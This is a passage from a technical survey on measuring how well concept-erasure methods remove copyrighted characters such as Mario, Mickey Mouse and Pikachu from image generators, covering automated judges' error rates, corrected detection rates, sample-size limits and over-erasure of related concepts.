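where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. GPT-4V's kappa against the majority was 0.65, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about half the pictures. Most pairs of human raters scored between 0.6 and 0.8. People therefore disagree about these pictures too, and no judge could match all of them.

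A judge's accuracy score counts two kinds of mistake together. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of pictures with the character in which the judge finds it. Specificity is the share of pictures without the character that the judge correctly marks as not showing it. Low sensitivity makes an erasure look more complete than it is, and low specificity makes it look less complete.

*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (HUB; Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) shows the judge three pictures that the base model made from a prompt, then a fourth that the model after erasure made from the same prompt. The judge first checks that at least one of the three shows the target, and answers "wrong" if none does. Otherwise, it lists the target's features, compares the fourth picture with them one by one, and answers "yes", "no" or "idk" (I don't know).

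In the main text, Moon and colleagues say that this judge, which runs on the model InternVL2.5-8B, has an accuracy of 83.2% on protected characters. Their appendix shows that the figure is its sensitivity, averaged over five Disney and Universal characters with about 90 pictures each. They also tried Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the judge:

| Character | Found, InternVL | Found, Qwen | False alarms, InternVL | False alarms, Qwen |
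|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Duck | 82.2% | 86.9% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Mickey Mouse | 90.0% | 69.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Minion | 80.0% | 91.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Olaf | 83.3% | 79.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Winnie the Pooh | 80.3% | 98.7% | 4.5% | 1.1% |
| Average | 83.2% | 85.1% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

The averages are close, but Qwen missed nearly a third of the Mickeys and almost none of the Poohs. If Qwen judged images from an erased model, Mickey would seem easier to remove than Pooh even if both erasures worked equally well.

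The judge's written reasoning is not always sound. In one of HUB's examples, a model drew a figure after erasure in a green hat with a red shape on it. The judge first wrote that this matched Mario's red hat with the M, then correctly answered "no". A tester who counts an "idk" answer as an absence will also record half-erased characters as fully removed.

### Near misses

HUB's low rate of false alarms probably makes the judge look more reliable than it is. HUB tested the judge on ready-made pictures of well-known characters who are easy to tell apart, such as Olaf the snowman and Mickey Mouse. A model with a character erased is more likely to produce a partial likeness, such as a man with Mario's build and overalls but a different face.

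The Rutgers study tested judges on 200 images for each of five characters: Iron Man, Batman, Spider-Man, Superman and Mario. Some images showed the character, while others resembled him but didn't show him, according to the human labels. Most of these lookalikes were made with the character's name as a negative prompt. Ten people who knew all five characters voted on whether 50 of the hardest images showed the character.

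The seven vision-language models usually found the real characters, and Claude 3.5 had a recall of 100% for all five. Precision, the share of a judge's detections that are correct, was much lower. Without labelled examples, GPT-4o had a precision of 0.37 for Batman, 0.43 for Spider-Man and 0.71 for Mario. Showing it labelled examples raised its precision to 0.57 for Spider-Man but only to 0.39 for Batman.

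These figures don't carry over directly to other tests, because precision depends on the share of pictures that contain the character, and the study chose difficult negative pictures. But they show that a judge can identify every picture of Batman partly by labeling other people in capes as Batman too.

When the researchers asked GPT-4o mini to explain its false alarms, it cited individual features: a moustache, hat, overalls and gloves for Mario, a web-slinging pose for Spider-Man, and a mask, cape and dark colours for Batman. They conclude that the models lack the ability to judge a picture as a whole, which the task requires. That may be right, but these explanations are limited evidence for it. The researchers asked for "a plausible reason" why the picture violated the owner's rights, so the model may have given a justification that played no part in its original answer. The human label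 is also debatable for a figure with Mario's hat, moustache, overalls and gloves, because it looks so much like Mario.

Using a program to remove the background before the judge saw the image didn't solve the problem. Precision still ranged from 0.40 for Spider-Man and Iron Man to 0.65 for Mario.

False alarms of this kind are likely to hurt some erasure methods more than others. Li and colleagues' learned anchors are designed to keep the character's outline, so they produce many near misses. A method that replaces Mario with an empty street would avoid these false alarms, although most users would prefer the near miss.

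*CopyJudge* (2025) tries to make the judge's reasoning more like a court's. It follows a test that American courts developed for computer programs. The court breaks a work into its elements, sets aside those that copyright doesn't protect, and compares what is left. In *CopyJudge*, several vision-language models debate the comparison before the system gives a score and its reasons. Setting aside unprotected elements addresses the false alarms over capes and moustaches, which nobody owns, but it could go too far with characters. If a system sets aside Mario's moustache, then his cap, then his overalls, it will have nothing left to compare, even though copyright protects the combination.

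### Resemblance from 0 to 4

A yes-or-no answer can't show that Mario has been only half erased. In their March 2026 study of Mario, Pham and colleagues used a graded scale instead. They gave the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-72B a reference picture of Mario and a generated picture, and told it to consider four things: shape and silhouette, colour palette, linework and texture, and facial features, which the instructions describe as the most decisive.

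| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | No resemblance |
| 1 | A loose similarity, such as the hair colour or outline, but almost certainly a different character |
| 2 | Some key features match, but the resemblance is ambiguous or inconsistent |
| 3 | Apparently the character, though altered or drawn differently |
| 4 | Clearly the character |

They then averaged the scores and converted them to percentages, so that 4 becomes 100. (They call the result a GPT-score, after an earlier study, although the judge is Qwen.)

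Two pictures can both score 2 while keeping different features of the character. One might have Mario's colours and build with a stranger's face, and the other might have Mario's face on a figure in green. A company worried about a lawsuit would want to tell them apart, because the second is probably the greater risk.

The average score doesn't show how often a method fails to remove the character. A method could score 12.5 out of 100 because one picture in eight is a perfect Mario and the rest look nothing like him, or because half the pictures score 1 out of 4 and none of them show him. Pham and colleagues' overall score of 12.7 for the method AP fits either description. Reporting the share of pictures that score 3 or 4 alongside the average would distinguish the two cases.

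Two of the criteria, linework and faces, don't fully suit characters. Linework is part of style, so a new character drawn in the style of a Mario game can gain points for something copyright doesn't protect. The emphasis on faces comes from the version of the scale that Pham and colleagues wrote for celebrities. This emphasis works for Mario, but Batman's mask covers most of his face, and people recognise him mainly by his outline. The paper doesn't compare the judge's Mario scores with those of human raters, so the judge's error rate on this task is unknown.

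### Human raters

Human judgment is the obvious standard for all these programs, but collecting it is slow and expensive, so researchers mostly use it to check an automatic judge on a few hundred pictures.

The choice of raters affects the result. The Rutgers study admitted only people who knew all five characters, and they probably caught more partial resemblances than the general public would. The study by He and colleagues used six of its own authors, who know more about the subject than most people and also know the experiment's purpose.

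A rater who reads the prompt "Mario at the beach" before seeing a picture of a man in a red cap will be inclined to see Mario. The vision-language models had a similar problem, doing worse when the question named the character. A careful test would show the pictures without their prompts, mix in pictures from the base model and from the anchor prompt ("a plumber at the beach"), and not tell the raters which model made which. The base model's pictures are there to check whether raters can recognise the character, and the anchor pictures to measure how often they see him when he isn't there.

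### A judge that is independent of the generator

Using CLIP to judge Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures is risky because the generator's text encoder comes from CLIP. If the encoder ties the word "Mario" too closely to overalls, the generator may draw overalls too readily, and CLIP may classify any overalls as Mario. Some methods also edit or search through the encoder's embeddings, so they may find a change that shifts CLIP's score a lot but looks small to a person.

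It makes sense to judge with a model that shares no parts with the generator. *Erasing with Precision* (Fuchi and Takagi, 2025) tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, so it kept that model's text encoder out of the evaluation. It used a different version of CLIP, the text encoder ModernBERT, GPT-4o to write captions, and PaliGemma to detect the target. The separation isn't complete, since one of the paper's measures of picture quality uses an image encoder from the same CLIP family as the generator's text encoder.

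Their evaluation, EraseEval, has three criteria. An erased model should still follow the rest of a prompt that names the target, should not draw the target when a related prompt leaves out the name, and should still draw everything else. For the first, GPT-4o captions a picture from the base model and one from the erased model, and the score is

$$M_1 = \lambda \cos\big(T(\text{caption}_{\text{base}}),\ T(\text{caption}_{\text{erased}})\big)$$

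where $T$ is the text encoder. The factor $\lambda$ is 0 if both the caption and the detector find the target in the erased model's picture, and 1 otherwise. The second score, $M_2$, works the same way with indirect prompts, but compares the pictures themselves. Two more scores, $M_3$ and $M_4$, measure how well text match and picture quality survive on unrelated prompts. The overall result is the geometric mean

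$$M = \sqrt[4]{M_1 M_2 M_3 M_4}$$

so a method that fails completely on one criterion gets zero overall.

Fuchi and Takagi tested 11 methods on 18 concepts, four of which were copyrighted or trademarked: Pikachu, Iron Man, Homer Simpson and the Starbucks logo. The table gives the averages over those four for some of the methods. SDD (Safe Distillation Diffusion) is another method that retrains the model.

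| Method | Name in the prompt ($M_1$) | Indirect prompt ($M_2$) | Text match, unrelated prompts ($M_3$) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 0.963 | 0.678 | 0.996 | 0.897 |
| UCE | 0.961 | 0.640 | 0.994 | 0.881 |
| Receler | 0.951 | 0.617 | 0.973 | 0.869 |
| ESD | 0.969 | 0.460 | 0.992 | 0.815 |
| Concept Ablation | 0.970 | 0.425 | 1.000 | 0.801 |
| SPM | 0.963 | 0.516 | 0.982 | 0.791 |
| SDD | 0.940 | 0.582 | 0.399 | 0.000 |

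Fuchi and Takagi conclude that copyrighted content is fairly easy to erase when the prompt names it, that most methods are weaker against rewording, and that the usual scores on unrelated prompts differ little between methods. The finding about rewording agrees with Pham and colleagues' results for Mario. The finding about prompts that name the content deserves more caution, because $M_1$ seems to be about as high for bad pictures as for good ones. SDD damaged the generator so badly that its quality score on unrelated prompts was zero, yet its $M_1$ was 0.940, close to the other methods' scores. The text encoder probably gives most picture captions a high similarity whatever they describe.

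$M_2$ can give a failed removal a high score. The score rises as the erased model's picture more closely resembles a base model's picture that contains the character. If a method leaves Pikachu untouched and either the captioner or the detector misses him, $\lambda$ stays at 1 and the method scores close to the maximum. Requiring both judges to agree that the character is present makes false alarms rarer but these misses more common.

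### From a detection rate to a true rate

If a tester knows how often a judge errs, the detection rate can be corrected. Write $r$ for the observed rate, $p$ for the true rate, $S$ for sensitivity and $F$ for the rate of false alarms, which is one minus specificity. The judge reports the character in a share $S$ of the pictures that contain it and a share $F$ of those that don't:

$$r = Sp + F(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{r - F}{S - F}$$

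Take an invented judge with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.98, and assume that it finds Mario in 5% of an erased model's pictures. The true rate is then

$$\frac{0.05 - 0.02}{0.70 - 0.02} \approx 0.044$$

or about 4.4%. The misses and false alarms nearly cancel out here, but only by luck. If the specificity were 0.95 instead, false alarms alone could account for the whole 5%, and the estimate would be zero.

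The error rates that Moon and colleagues measured show the same effect with real characters. If InternVL detects the character in 5% of pictures for both Olaf and Pooh, the formula gives true rates of about 5.8% for Olaf and 0.7% for Pooh, because InternVL raises far more false alarms for Pooh. The calculation assumes that its error rates on ordinary pictures also hold for an erased model's pictures, which is doubtful for the reasons above. A better approach would be to have people label a few hundred of the erased model's own pictures and measure the judge's error rates on those.

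Even a perfect judge can say only so much about a small sample. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no Marios in $n$ independent pictures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the judge is perfect and each picture has a fresh random start, no detections in 100 pictures are still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and none in 10,000 with a rate of up to about 0.03%. On a service that receives a million similar requests, 0.03% is 300 pictures of Mario. With the invented judge's sensitivity of 0.70, the limit for 100 pictures rises to about 4.2%. Fuchi and Takagi made five pictures for each prompt in their first two tests, and five clean pictures from one prompt are compatible with a true rate of up to 45%. These limits apply only to the kinds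 of prompt in the sample.

A detection rate means little without the unedited model's rate from the same judge and prompts. In HUB, the judge found the target character in 68.3% of the unedited model's pictures, across ten characters. Correcting for the judge's average error rates raises that figure to about 82%, so the unedited model seems to have drawn the characters considerably more often than the judge detected them.

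Dividing the detection rate after erasure by the rate before it removes part of the judge's error. If a judge has no false alarms and misses the same share of characters in both sets of pictures, its sensitivity cancels out and the ratio is exact. False alarms don't cancel out, so with the invented judge, a fall from 65% to 5% suggests that 7.7% of the Marios remain, while the corrected rates, 92.6% and 4.4%, give 4.8%. The judge's sensitivity may also differ between the two sets, because a half-erased Mario is harder to spot than a complete one. A judge that misses more of the half-erased ones will overstate the erasure's success.

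## What happens to similar characters and to the rest of the picture

Removing Mickey Mouse from a generator may also stop it from drawing Minnie Mouse, kings, or the surfboard Mickey was supposed to be riding. This is called over-erasure, and a detection rate for Mickey doesn't measure it because it only counts how often Mickey appears.

### Why removal spills over

An attention-based method changes a matrix $W$ that turns the embedding of each word into a key or a value. Write $m$ for Mickey's embedding and $n$ for Minnie's, both scaled to length 1, and suppose that their cosine similarity is 0.8 (an invented figure). The engineer wants Mickey's output to move by $\Delta$, from its old value to the anchor's. The edit $D$, which the engineer adds to $W$, must therefore satisfy $Dm = \Delta$. Many matrices do. The smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

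$$D = \Delta\, m^{T}$$

and its effect on Minnie is

$$Dn = \Delta\,(m^{T}n) = 0.8\,\Delta$$

Minnie's output moves four-fifths as far as Mickey's and in the same direction, although she was not a target of the edit. The output for a word with a cosine of 0.1 to Mickey would move by only $0.1\Delta$.

The engineer can protect Minnie by adding her to the list of concepts to preserve. If the edit may be as large as it needs to be, it can hold her exactly in place:

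$$D = \Delta\,\frac{(m - 0.8\,n)^{T}}{0.36}$$

Multiplying this by $m$ gives $\Delta$, and multiplying it by $n$ gives zero. But the entries of the new edit are about 1.7 times as large on average, and this can harm concepts that aren't on the list. If a third concept has a cosine of 0.6 with Mickey and 0.3 with Minnie, the unprotected edit moves it by $0.6\Delta$. The new edit moves it by $(0.6 - 0.24)/0.36 = 1$ times $\Delta$, as far as it moves Mickey.

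Methods usually limit this by penalising large edits as well. The last row of the table gives equal weight to removing Mickey, preserving Minnie and keeping the edit small:

| Edit | Mickey moves | Minnie moves | Third concept moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest edit, nobody protected | $\Delta$ | $0.8\Delta$ | $0.6\Delta$ |
| Minnie held in place, any size allowed | $\Delta$ | 0 | $\Delta$ |
| Minnie protected, large edits penalised | $0.40\Delta$ | $0.24\Delta$ | $0.29\Delta$ |

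With the penalty, Mickey moves only 40% of the way to the anchor, and Minnie still moves. *SPEED* (Li et al.) proves that a weighted compromise between erasing and preserving, such as UCE's, always leaves some error on the preserved concepts. SPEED's edits leave every concept on the list unchanged, as in the second row.

Each independent concept on the list of protected concepts removes one dimension from the space of permitted edits. To keep the list short, SPEED keeps only the candidates that an unprotected edit would move further than average. With a single target, that distance is proportional to the overlap between the candidate's embedding and the target's, so the filter picks out the target's closest neighbours. SPEED then adds slightly altered copies of those neighbours to the list, to protect the area around each one as well as the exact name.

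The calculation covers one matrix, but a picture depends on many layers, so a move of $0.8\Delta$ doesn't mean that Minnie is 80% gone. She might still look almost the same, or a much smaller move might be enough to erase her, so someone has to generate the pictures and look at them.

### HUB's ten characters

Moon and colleagues did this on a large scale for HUB, in the version presented at the ICCV computer vision conference in 2025. Their ten intellectual property targets are Buzz Lightyear, Homer Simpson, Luigi, Mario, Mickey Mouse, Pikachu, Snoopy, Sonic, SpongeBob and Stitch. For each one, a language model listed 15 broad attributes, such as attire, action and surroundings, and wrote about 10,000 prompts that combined up to three of them. One prompt describes Pikachu in a medieval knight's armour, holding a sword.

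Each character was erased separately from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with seven methods, including Safe Latent Diffusion, a form of negative prompting, and Selective Amnesia. Selective Amnesia retrains the model with techniques from continual learning, which are meant to stop a network from losing old skills as it learns new ones.

To measure over-erasure, Moon and colleagues took the 100 entries in WordNet, a dictionary database, that CLIP places closest to the target. They generated ten pictures of each with the prompt "a photo of" plus the word, and counted how many showed what the word names. The table gives averages over the ten characters:

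| Method | Target found | Close concepts drawn | Target found, translated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.3% | 57.8% | 51.0% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 34.9% | 52.5% | 15.0% |
| Concept Ablation | 33.0% | 55.2% | 25.3% |
| ESD | 4.7% | 32.9% | 1.6% |
| UCE | 3.4% | 50.3% | 1.4% |
| Selective Amnesia | 16.3% | 19.9% | 9.0% |
| Receler | 2.6% | 37.1% | 0.8% |
| MACE | 5.0% | 38.3% | 5.7% |

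Receler removes the characters most thoroughly but keeps only 64% of the base model's success with similar concepts. UCE removes almost as much and keeps 87%. Concept Ablation keeps 96%, but it leaves the target in a third of the pictures, so its apparent precision is partly due to a weak edit. Selective Amnesia does badly at both removal and preservation, and it takes 476 hours of computing per character, compared with a few seconds for UCE.

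A language model translated 1,000 of each character's prompts into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese. The figures in the last column are low partly because the base model also produces fewer recognizable characters from translated prompts. Its detection rate for Mario falls from 71.3% in English to 30.3% in translation, probably because its text encoder learned mostly from English. Relative to the base model, five of the methods erase more thoroughly in translation than in English, but MACE erases less thoroughly. It leaves 7% of the base model's detections in English and 11% in the other languages, and its absolute detection rate for Pikachu rises from 2.2% to 9.0%. Many characters keep their names in translation, so the change may have come from the words around the name.

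HUB also includes prompts that a search program optimised to be close to the character's name in CLIP's embedding space. The base model drew the character for 39.3% of these prompts, compared with 0.9% for Receler's models and 2.0% for UCE's.

Receler probably harms general picture quality less than Moon and colleagues' results suggest. They used FID, where lower is better, to compare pictures generated from ordinary captions with real photographs. Receler averages 16.3 across the ten characters, compared with 13.2 for the base model, but eight of the ten scores are between 13.3 and 14.5. SpongeBob and Stitch score 26.3 and 25.5, almost exactly the same as with Selective Amnesia. The two methods' results for these characters also nearly match on three other measures, so a mix-up of files seems the most likely explanation. Without these two characters, Receler's average would be 13.9.

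### Minnie, kings and bananas

An average over 100 words can hide the loss of the most important one. After UCE erased Mickey Mouse, the model still drew close concepts 84% as often as before. It drew no Minnies at all. The next table shows how many of ten pictures were successful for a few of HUB's examples:

| Method | Minnie Mouse, Mickey erased | King, Mickey erased | Banana, Pikachu erased | Yellow bird, Pikachu erased | Mickey, Pikachu erased |
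|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 8 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Concept Ablation | 9 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| ESD | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| UCE | 0 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Selective Amnesia | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Receler | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| MACE | 0 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 5 |

None of the seven methods removed Mickey and kept Minnie. Four erased Minnie completely, and the two that kept her, Safe Latent Diffusion and Concept Ablation, also left Mickey in about half of their pictures. The calculation predicts roughly this result for two names that share a word and two characters that share a design. Adding Minnie to UCE's list of preserved concepts would probably help keep her but make the removal of Mickey somewhat less effective.

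The damage to pictures of bananas is harder to excuse. The prompt "A photo of banana" produced a banana in eight pictures out of ten before Pikachu was erased, but in only one or two after erasure with ESD, Selective Amnesia or Receler. In an example that Moon and colleagues show, the model edited with MACE still draws a banana but gets its colour wrong. They take this as a sign that the methods remove the character along with features near it in CLIP's embedding space, in this case yellow. Results for lemons were similar, with success falling from nine pictures out of ten to one after erasure with Receler.

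Moon and colleagues picked the Pikachu examples by hand to illustrate the problem, so they are not typical of the 100 words. Ten pictures is also a small sample, and a model that draws no Minnies in ten attempts could still have a true rate as high as 26%. Even so, a fall from nine to zero is far too large to be due to chance.

### The Snoopy test

Many erasure papers use a smaller test from the work on SPM. The researcher first erases Snoopy and generates pictures of Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob and Pikachu. Next the researcher erases Mickey as well, and finally SpongeBob, after which Pikachu should be the only one of the four the model can still draw. The prompts come from 80 short templates, such as "a photo of" followed by the character's name.

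The usual measure of damage is FID. A network trained on photographs, Inception V3, converts every picture into a list of features. The researcher then computes the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the features for each of two sets of pictures, and compares them:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. In the Snoopy test, one set consists of the base model's Mickeys and the other of the erased model's Mickeys, so a score of zero would mean that nothing had changed. (HUB's FID, which compares generated pictures with photographs, never gets near zero.)

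*SPEED* (2025) and *RASteer* (October 2026) both ran the test on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Wu and colleagues, who developed RASteer, also report how often CLIP recognised each character. Here are the results for Mickey after the removal of Snoopy alone, including RECE, an extension of UCE that repeatedly looks for embeddings that bring the target back and erases those too:

| Method | Snoopy recognised | Mickey recognised | Mickey's FID in *RASteer* | Mickey's FID in *SPEED* |
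|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 98.3% | 99.6% | 0 | 0 |
| SPM | 77.5% | 98.8% | 36 | – |
| UCE | 82.9% | 99.6% | 93 | 24.9 |
| RECE | 46.2% | 99.6% | 92 | 26.6 |
| MACE | 62.9% | 89.2% | 130 | 106.0 |
| ESD-u | 32.1% | 83.3% | 233 | – |
| SPEED | – | – | – | 23.4 |
| RASteer | 10.8% | 99.6% | 82 | – |

SPEED and RASteer both do well in their own papers' tests. SPEED had the lowest FID of the five methods in its comparison for all four surviving characters (the usual three plus Hello Kitty). Its lead also grew as more characters were erased. When the number of erased characters went from one to three, Pikachu's FID rose from 16.8 to 21.4 with SPEED and from 19.1 to 29.2 with UCE. RASteer removed Snoopy far more thoroughly than any rival in its table while leaving Mickey recognisable in nearly every picture.

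The numbers in the two papers can't be compared. UCE's FID for Mickey is 25 in one and 93 in the other, although both erase the same character from the same model. FID tends to be higher for small samples, and the percentages in *RASteer* are consistent with 240 pictures per character, while *SPEED* used 800. Sample size can't be the whole reason, because MACE's score differs much less between the papers. The two teams may have run UCE with different settings.

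FID also measures any change, wanted or not. CLIP still recognised Mickey in 99.6% of the pictures that produced a seemingly high score of 93. The change might be in the background, the pose or, as in one of SPEED's examples, the number of buttons on his clothes.

The recognition rates for Snoopy need to be compared with equal care. Wu and colleagues report that he was still recognisable in 82.9% of pictures after UCE, but HUB's judge detected him in only 3.8% of UCE's pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5. The two studies used different prompts and perhaps different anchors. The 82.9% may also be inflated because CLIP had only a short list of names to choose from.

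### Are these the right neighbours?

*DuMo* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes its three surviving characters from a list of well-known cartoon characters, choosing those whose names CLIP's text encoder places closest to Snoopy's. That is a sensible criterion for an edit to the text side of the model, but it doesn't ensure that the characters look alike. SpongeBob, for example, doesn't look much like Snoopy. All three are also extremely famous, so the model was probably trained on many pictures of them, and they may withstand an edit that would destroy a more obscure character.

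Dissimilar neighbours suit some methods particularly well. RASteer, which corrects the target's direction for its overlap with a keep list, is one of them. If $o$ is the squared cosine between the target's direction and a single kept character's, it removes a fraction $1 - o$ of the shared part. Wu and colleagues' formulas then give the following values for two invented neighbours:

| Cosine with the target's direction | Similar neighbour | Dissimilar neighbour |
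|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| After RASteer's correction | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| After removing the shared part completely | 0 | 0 |

The correction almost completely protects the dissimilar character but does little for the similar one. Wu and colleagues don't remove all of what the similar character shares with the target because that would leave a direction whose cosine with the original target is only 0.6, and their pictures show that Snoopy can then remain recognisable. A good result for Pikachu is therefore weak evidence of how RASteer would treat Minnie.

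Another problem with this test is that Wu and colleagues put the surviving characters on RASteer's keep list, so the characters measured were ones the method was already set to protect. They acknowledge that concepts the list represents poorly may still degrade. A stricter test would put Mickey, SpongeBob and Pikachu on the list and then measure Woodstock, Charlie Brown and a few cartoon dogs from outside *Peanuts*.

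The obvious similar subjects to check after erasing Mickey are Minnie and the public-domain 1928 version of Mickey. For Mario, they are an ordinary plumber and Luigi, who wears much the same clothes in green. HUB includes Mario and Luigi among its targets, but its published averages don't show whether a model can still generate Luigi after Mario is erased.

Whether a model can still draw Minnie after Mickey is removed shows how precise the edit is, but the company that wants Mickey removed also owns Minnie and probably wants her removed too. Keeping her matters in practice when a licence covers only some of a studio's characters, or when their copyrights expire at different times. For most users, the losses that matter are ordinary mice, cartoon mice that nobody owns, clowns and bananas. A good test would therefore report related characters and everyday subjects separately.

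A larger set of characters would help. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (Sakurai, Yan and Xu, 2026) tests removal on ten, including Mickey Mouse, Elsa and Sonic, with the more recent Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium. A tester could erase each of the ten in turn and ask the same yes-or-no question about every picture, such as "Is Elsa in this picture?", whether the character was meant to be erased or kept. That would give 90 pairs of an erased and a kept character, all measured on one scale. The Snoopy test often uses a CLIP score for the erased character and FID for the kept ones, and these can't be subtracted from each other because they are on different scales.

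The method of Sakurai and colleagues is also unusual in that it changes a picture only if it looks too similar to a prohibited concept. At each denoising step, the program estimates the finished picture and compares its CLIP embedding with those of the prohibited concepts. If a similarity exceeds 0.19, the program adjusts the encoded prompt and starts again from the same noise. A picture that stays below the threshold is identical to the base model's output. Pictures of bananas should therefore be unaffected, but a picture of Minnie might exceed the threshold for Mickey because she looks like him.

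### What cats and couches add

Two benchmarks of everyday things examine similarity more systematically than any test of characters so far. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) present EraseBench, which covers more than 100 concepts. They erased one concept at a time from Stable Diffusion with five methods and used CLIP to check four kinds of neighbour: things that look alike, such as a cat and a tiger; members of the same family, such as a goldfish and a guppy; artists with similar styles; and things often mentioned together, such as the sun and the moon. The fifth method in the table, AdvUnlearn, trains the model to resist prompts meant to bring the target back.

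| Method | Target still recognised (lookalike test) | Lookalikes recognised | Family members recognised | Other half of a pair recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 86.5% | 85.0% | 92.1% | 88.5% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 65.9% | – | 70.6% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 82.7% | – | 86.1% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 65.4% | 36.7% | 57.5% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 66.4% | 66.9% | 70.7% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 64.3% | 60.1% | 64.6% |

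UCE preserves similar characters best but leaves the target recognisable in 42% of pictures. HUB found the same trade-off for Concept Ablation. Receler again removes the target thoroughly but with heavy losses, especially for family members, whose recognition falls from 92% to 37%.

Concepts that usually appear together may be the closest parallel to characters. Mario and Luigi appear together in captions and also look alike, and EraseBench tests these two kinds of closeness separately. If the effects add up, Luigi should be at greater risk of damage than either the tiger or the moon, but nobody has measured this.

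Checking only whether a concept is recognisable can also miss damage to the picture. Amara and colleagues found misplaced limbs, cropped bodies and blurred detail in pictures of similar concepts that the model could still draw. After UCE had erased "cat", the score for freedom from visible flaws, given by a program trained on human ratings, fell from 87.7 to 72.4. Eleven people compared 50 pairs of pictures of concepts that should have survived, and mostly preferred the base model's versions for overall quality and lack of distortion.

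Amara and colleagues tried to repair the damage by adding tigers and panthers to the list of concepts to keep while erasing cats. The tigers improved, though not to their original quality. Adding houses, elephants and boats didn't help. Cats also began to reappear as the list of similar animals grew. The small calculation at the start of this section shows a similar tension, because an edit that has to leave a close neighbour alone can't move the target as far without becoming very large. This suggests that a tester should check whether Mickey has reappeared each time an engineer adds another mouse to the list.

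*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested six erasure methods with 5,056 prompts, which combined 79 everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials, such as "a small red wooden car". The researchers made four pictures per prompt and checked them with CLIP and three vision-language models. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, CLIP recognised 92% of the concepts that should survive before erasure and between 53% and 67% afterwards. Concepts closer to the target were preserved less well. With all six methods, erasing "blue couch" left the model unable to draw a blue chair.

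SPM had the lowest score of the six, 53%, although it changes the surviving characters less than any other method in the Snoopy test. In Saha and colleagues' test, most prompts share a colour, size or material with the target, while in the Snoopy test the names "Snoopy" and "Pikachu" have no words in common. A method that looks very precise when tested on famous names may be much less precise when tested on descriptions.

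The study also found that attributes can move from the erased object to another one. Saha and colleagues prompted for two objects and gave an attribute only to the erased one, as in "a wooden bench and a bird" with the bench erased. In the base model's pictures, CLIP found the attribute on the wrong object 35% of the time. After erasure, the rate ranged from 52% with UCE to 61% with SPM. One model dropped the bench and drew a wooden bird. The attention maps for that picture show the word "wooden" shifting from the bench to the bird once the bench was gone.

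The same thing could happen with a prompt such as "Mario in a golden cape and a dog", which might give the dog a golden cape. It would be more serious if Mario's own features moved to the dog, giving it a red cap and blue overalls. Saha and colleagues' results don't show this, because their attributes were separate words in the prompt, while Mario's cap comes with his name. They also didn't test any characters. Still, a tester who looks only for a stout man with a moustache would miss any features that had moved to the dog.

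### The rest of the scene

A user who asks for Sonic in sunglasses on a rock, overlooking a lake with a fish in it, still wants the rest of the scene when the model can no longer draw Sonic. HUB tests whether the rest of the scene appears, using 1,000 prompts for each character. A language model lists every physical thing in the prompt except the target character, which in this example gives sunglasses, a rock, a lake and a fish. A vision-language model then checks whether each one is in the picture.

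| Method | Other things present |
|---|---|
| Base model | 56.6% |
| Concept Ablation | 61.3% |
| MACE | 59.4% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 57.3% |
| UCE | 55.3% |
| ESD | 54.8% |
| Selective Amnesia | 52.5% |
| Receler | 51.4% |

Three methods do better than the untouched base model at drawing the rest of the scene. Moon and colleagues suggest that this is easier when the model doesn't also have to fit the character in. The effect is clearest for Pikachu. With him in the picture, the base model included only 37% of the other things, while the model with Pikachu erased by MACE included 73%. But the effect varies greatly between characters. After ESD erased Buzz Lightyear, the share fell from 54% to 30%, perhaps because the erasure also spilled over to the many things in his pictures that are tied to his name, such as spaceships and stars.

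The score usefully complements the CONS measure from He and colleagues, which measures only whether a picture fits the character's general type. The score can also cover other figures named in the prompt, such as Minnie in "Mickey and Minnie dancing". But it checks only whether things are present, so a picture would pass even if the rock floated above the lake or no figure wore the sunglasses shown in it.

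### LPIPS and SSIM

To measure composition, researchers generate the same prompt from the same random noise before and after erasure and compare the two pictures directly. The older of the two common measures is SSIM. It takes small matching windows $x$ and $y$ from the two pictures and computes

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2)}$$

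where $\mu$ is the average brightness of a window, $\sigma^2$ its variance, $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance between the two, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The score is the average over all windows. SSIM compares what lies at each position, so moving a figure slightly to the left can lower the score a good deal, even if a viewer would hardly notice.

LPIPS compares the two pictures as an image recognition network represents them:

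$$\text{LPIPS}(x,y) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w} \big\lVert w_l \odot (\hat{x}^l_{hw} - \hat{y}^l_{hw}) \big\rVert^2$$

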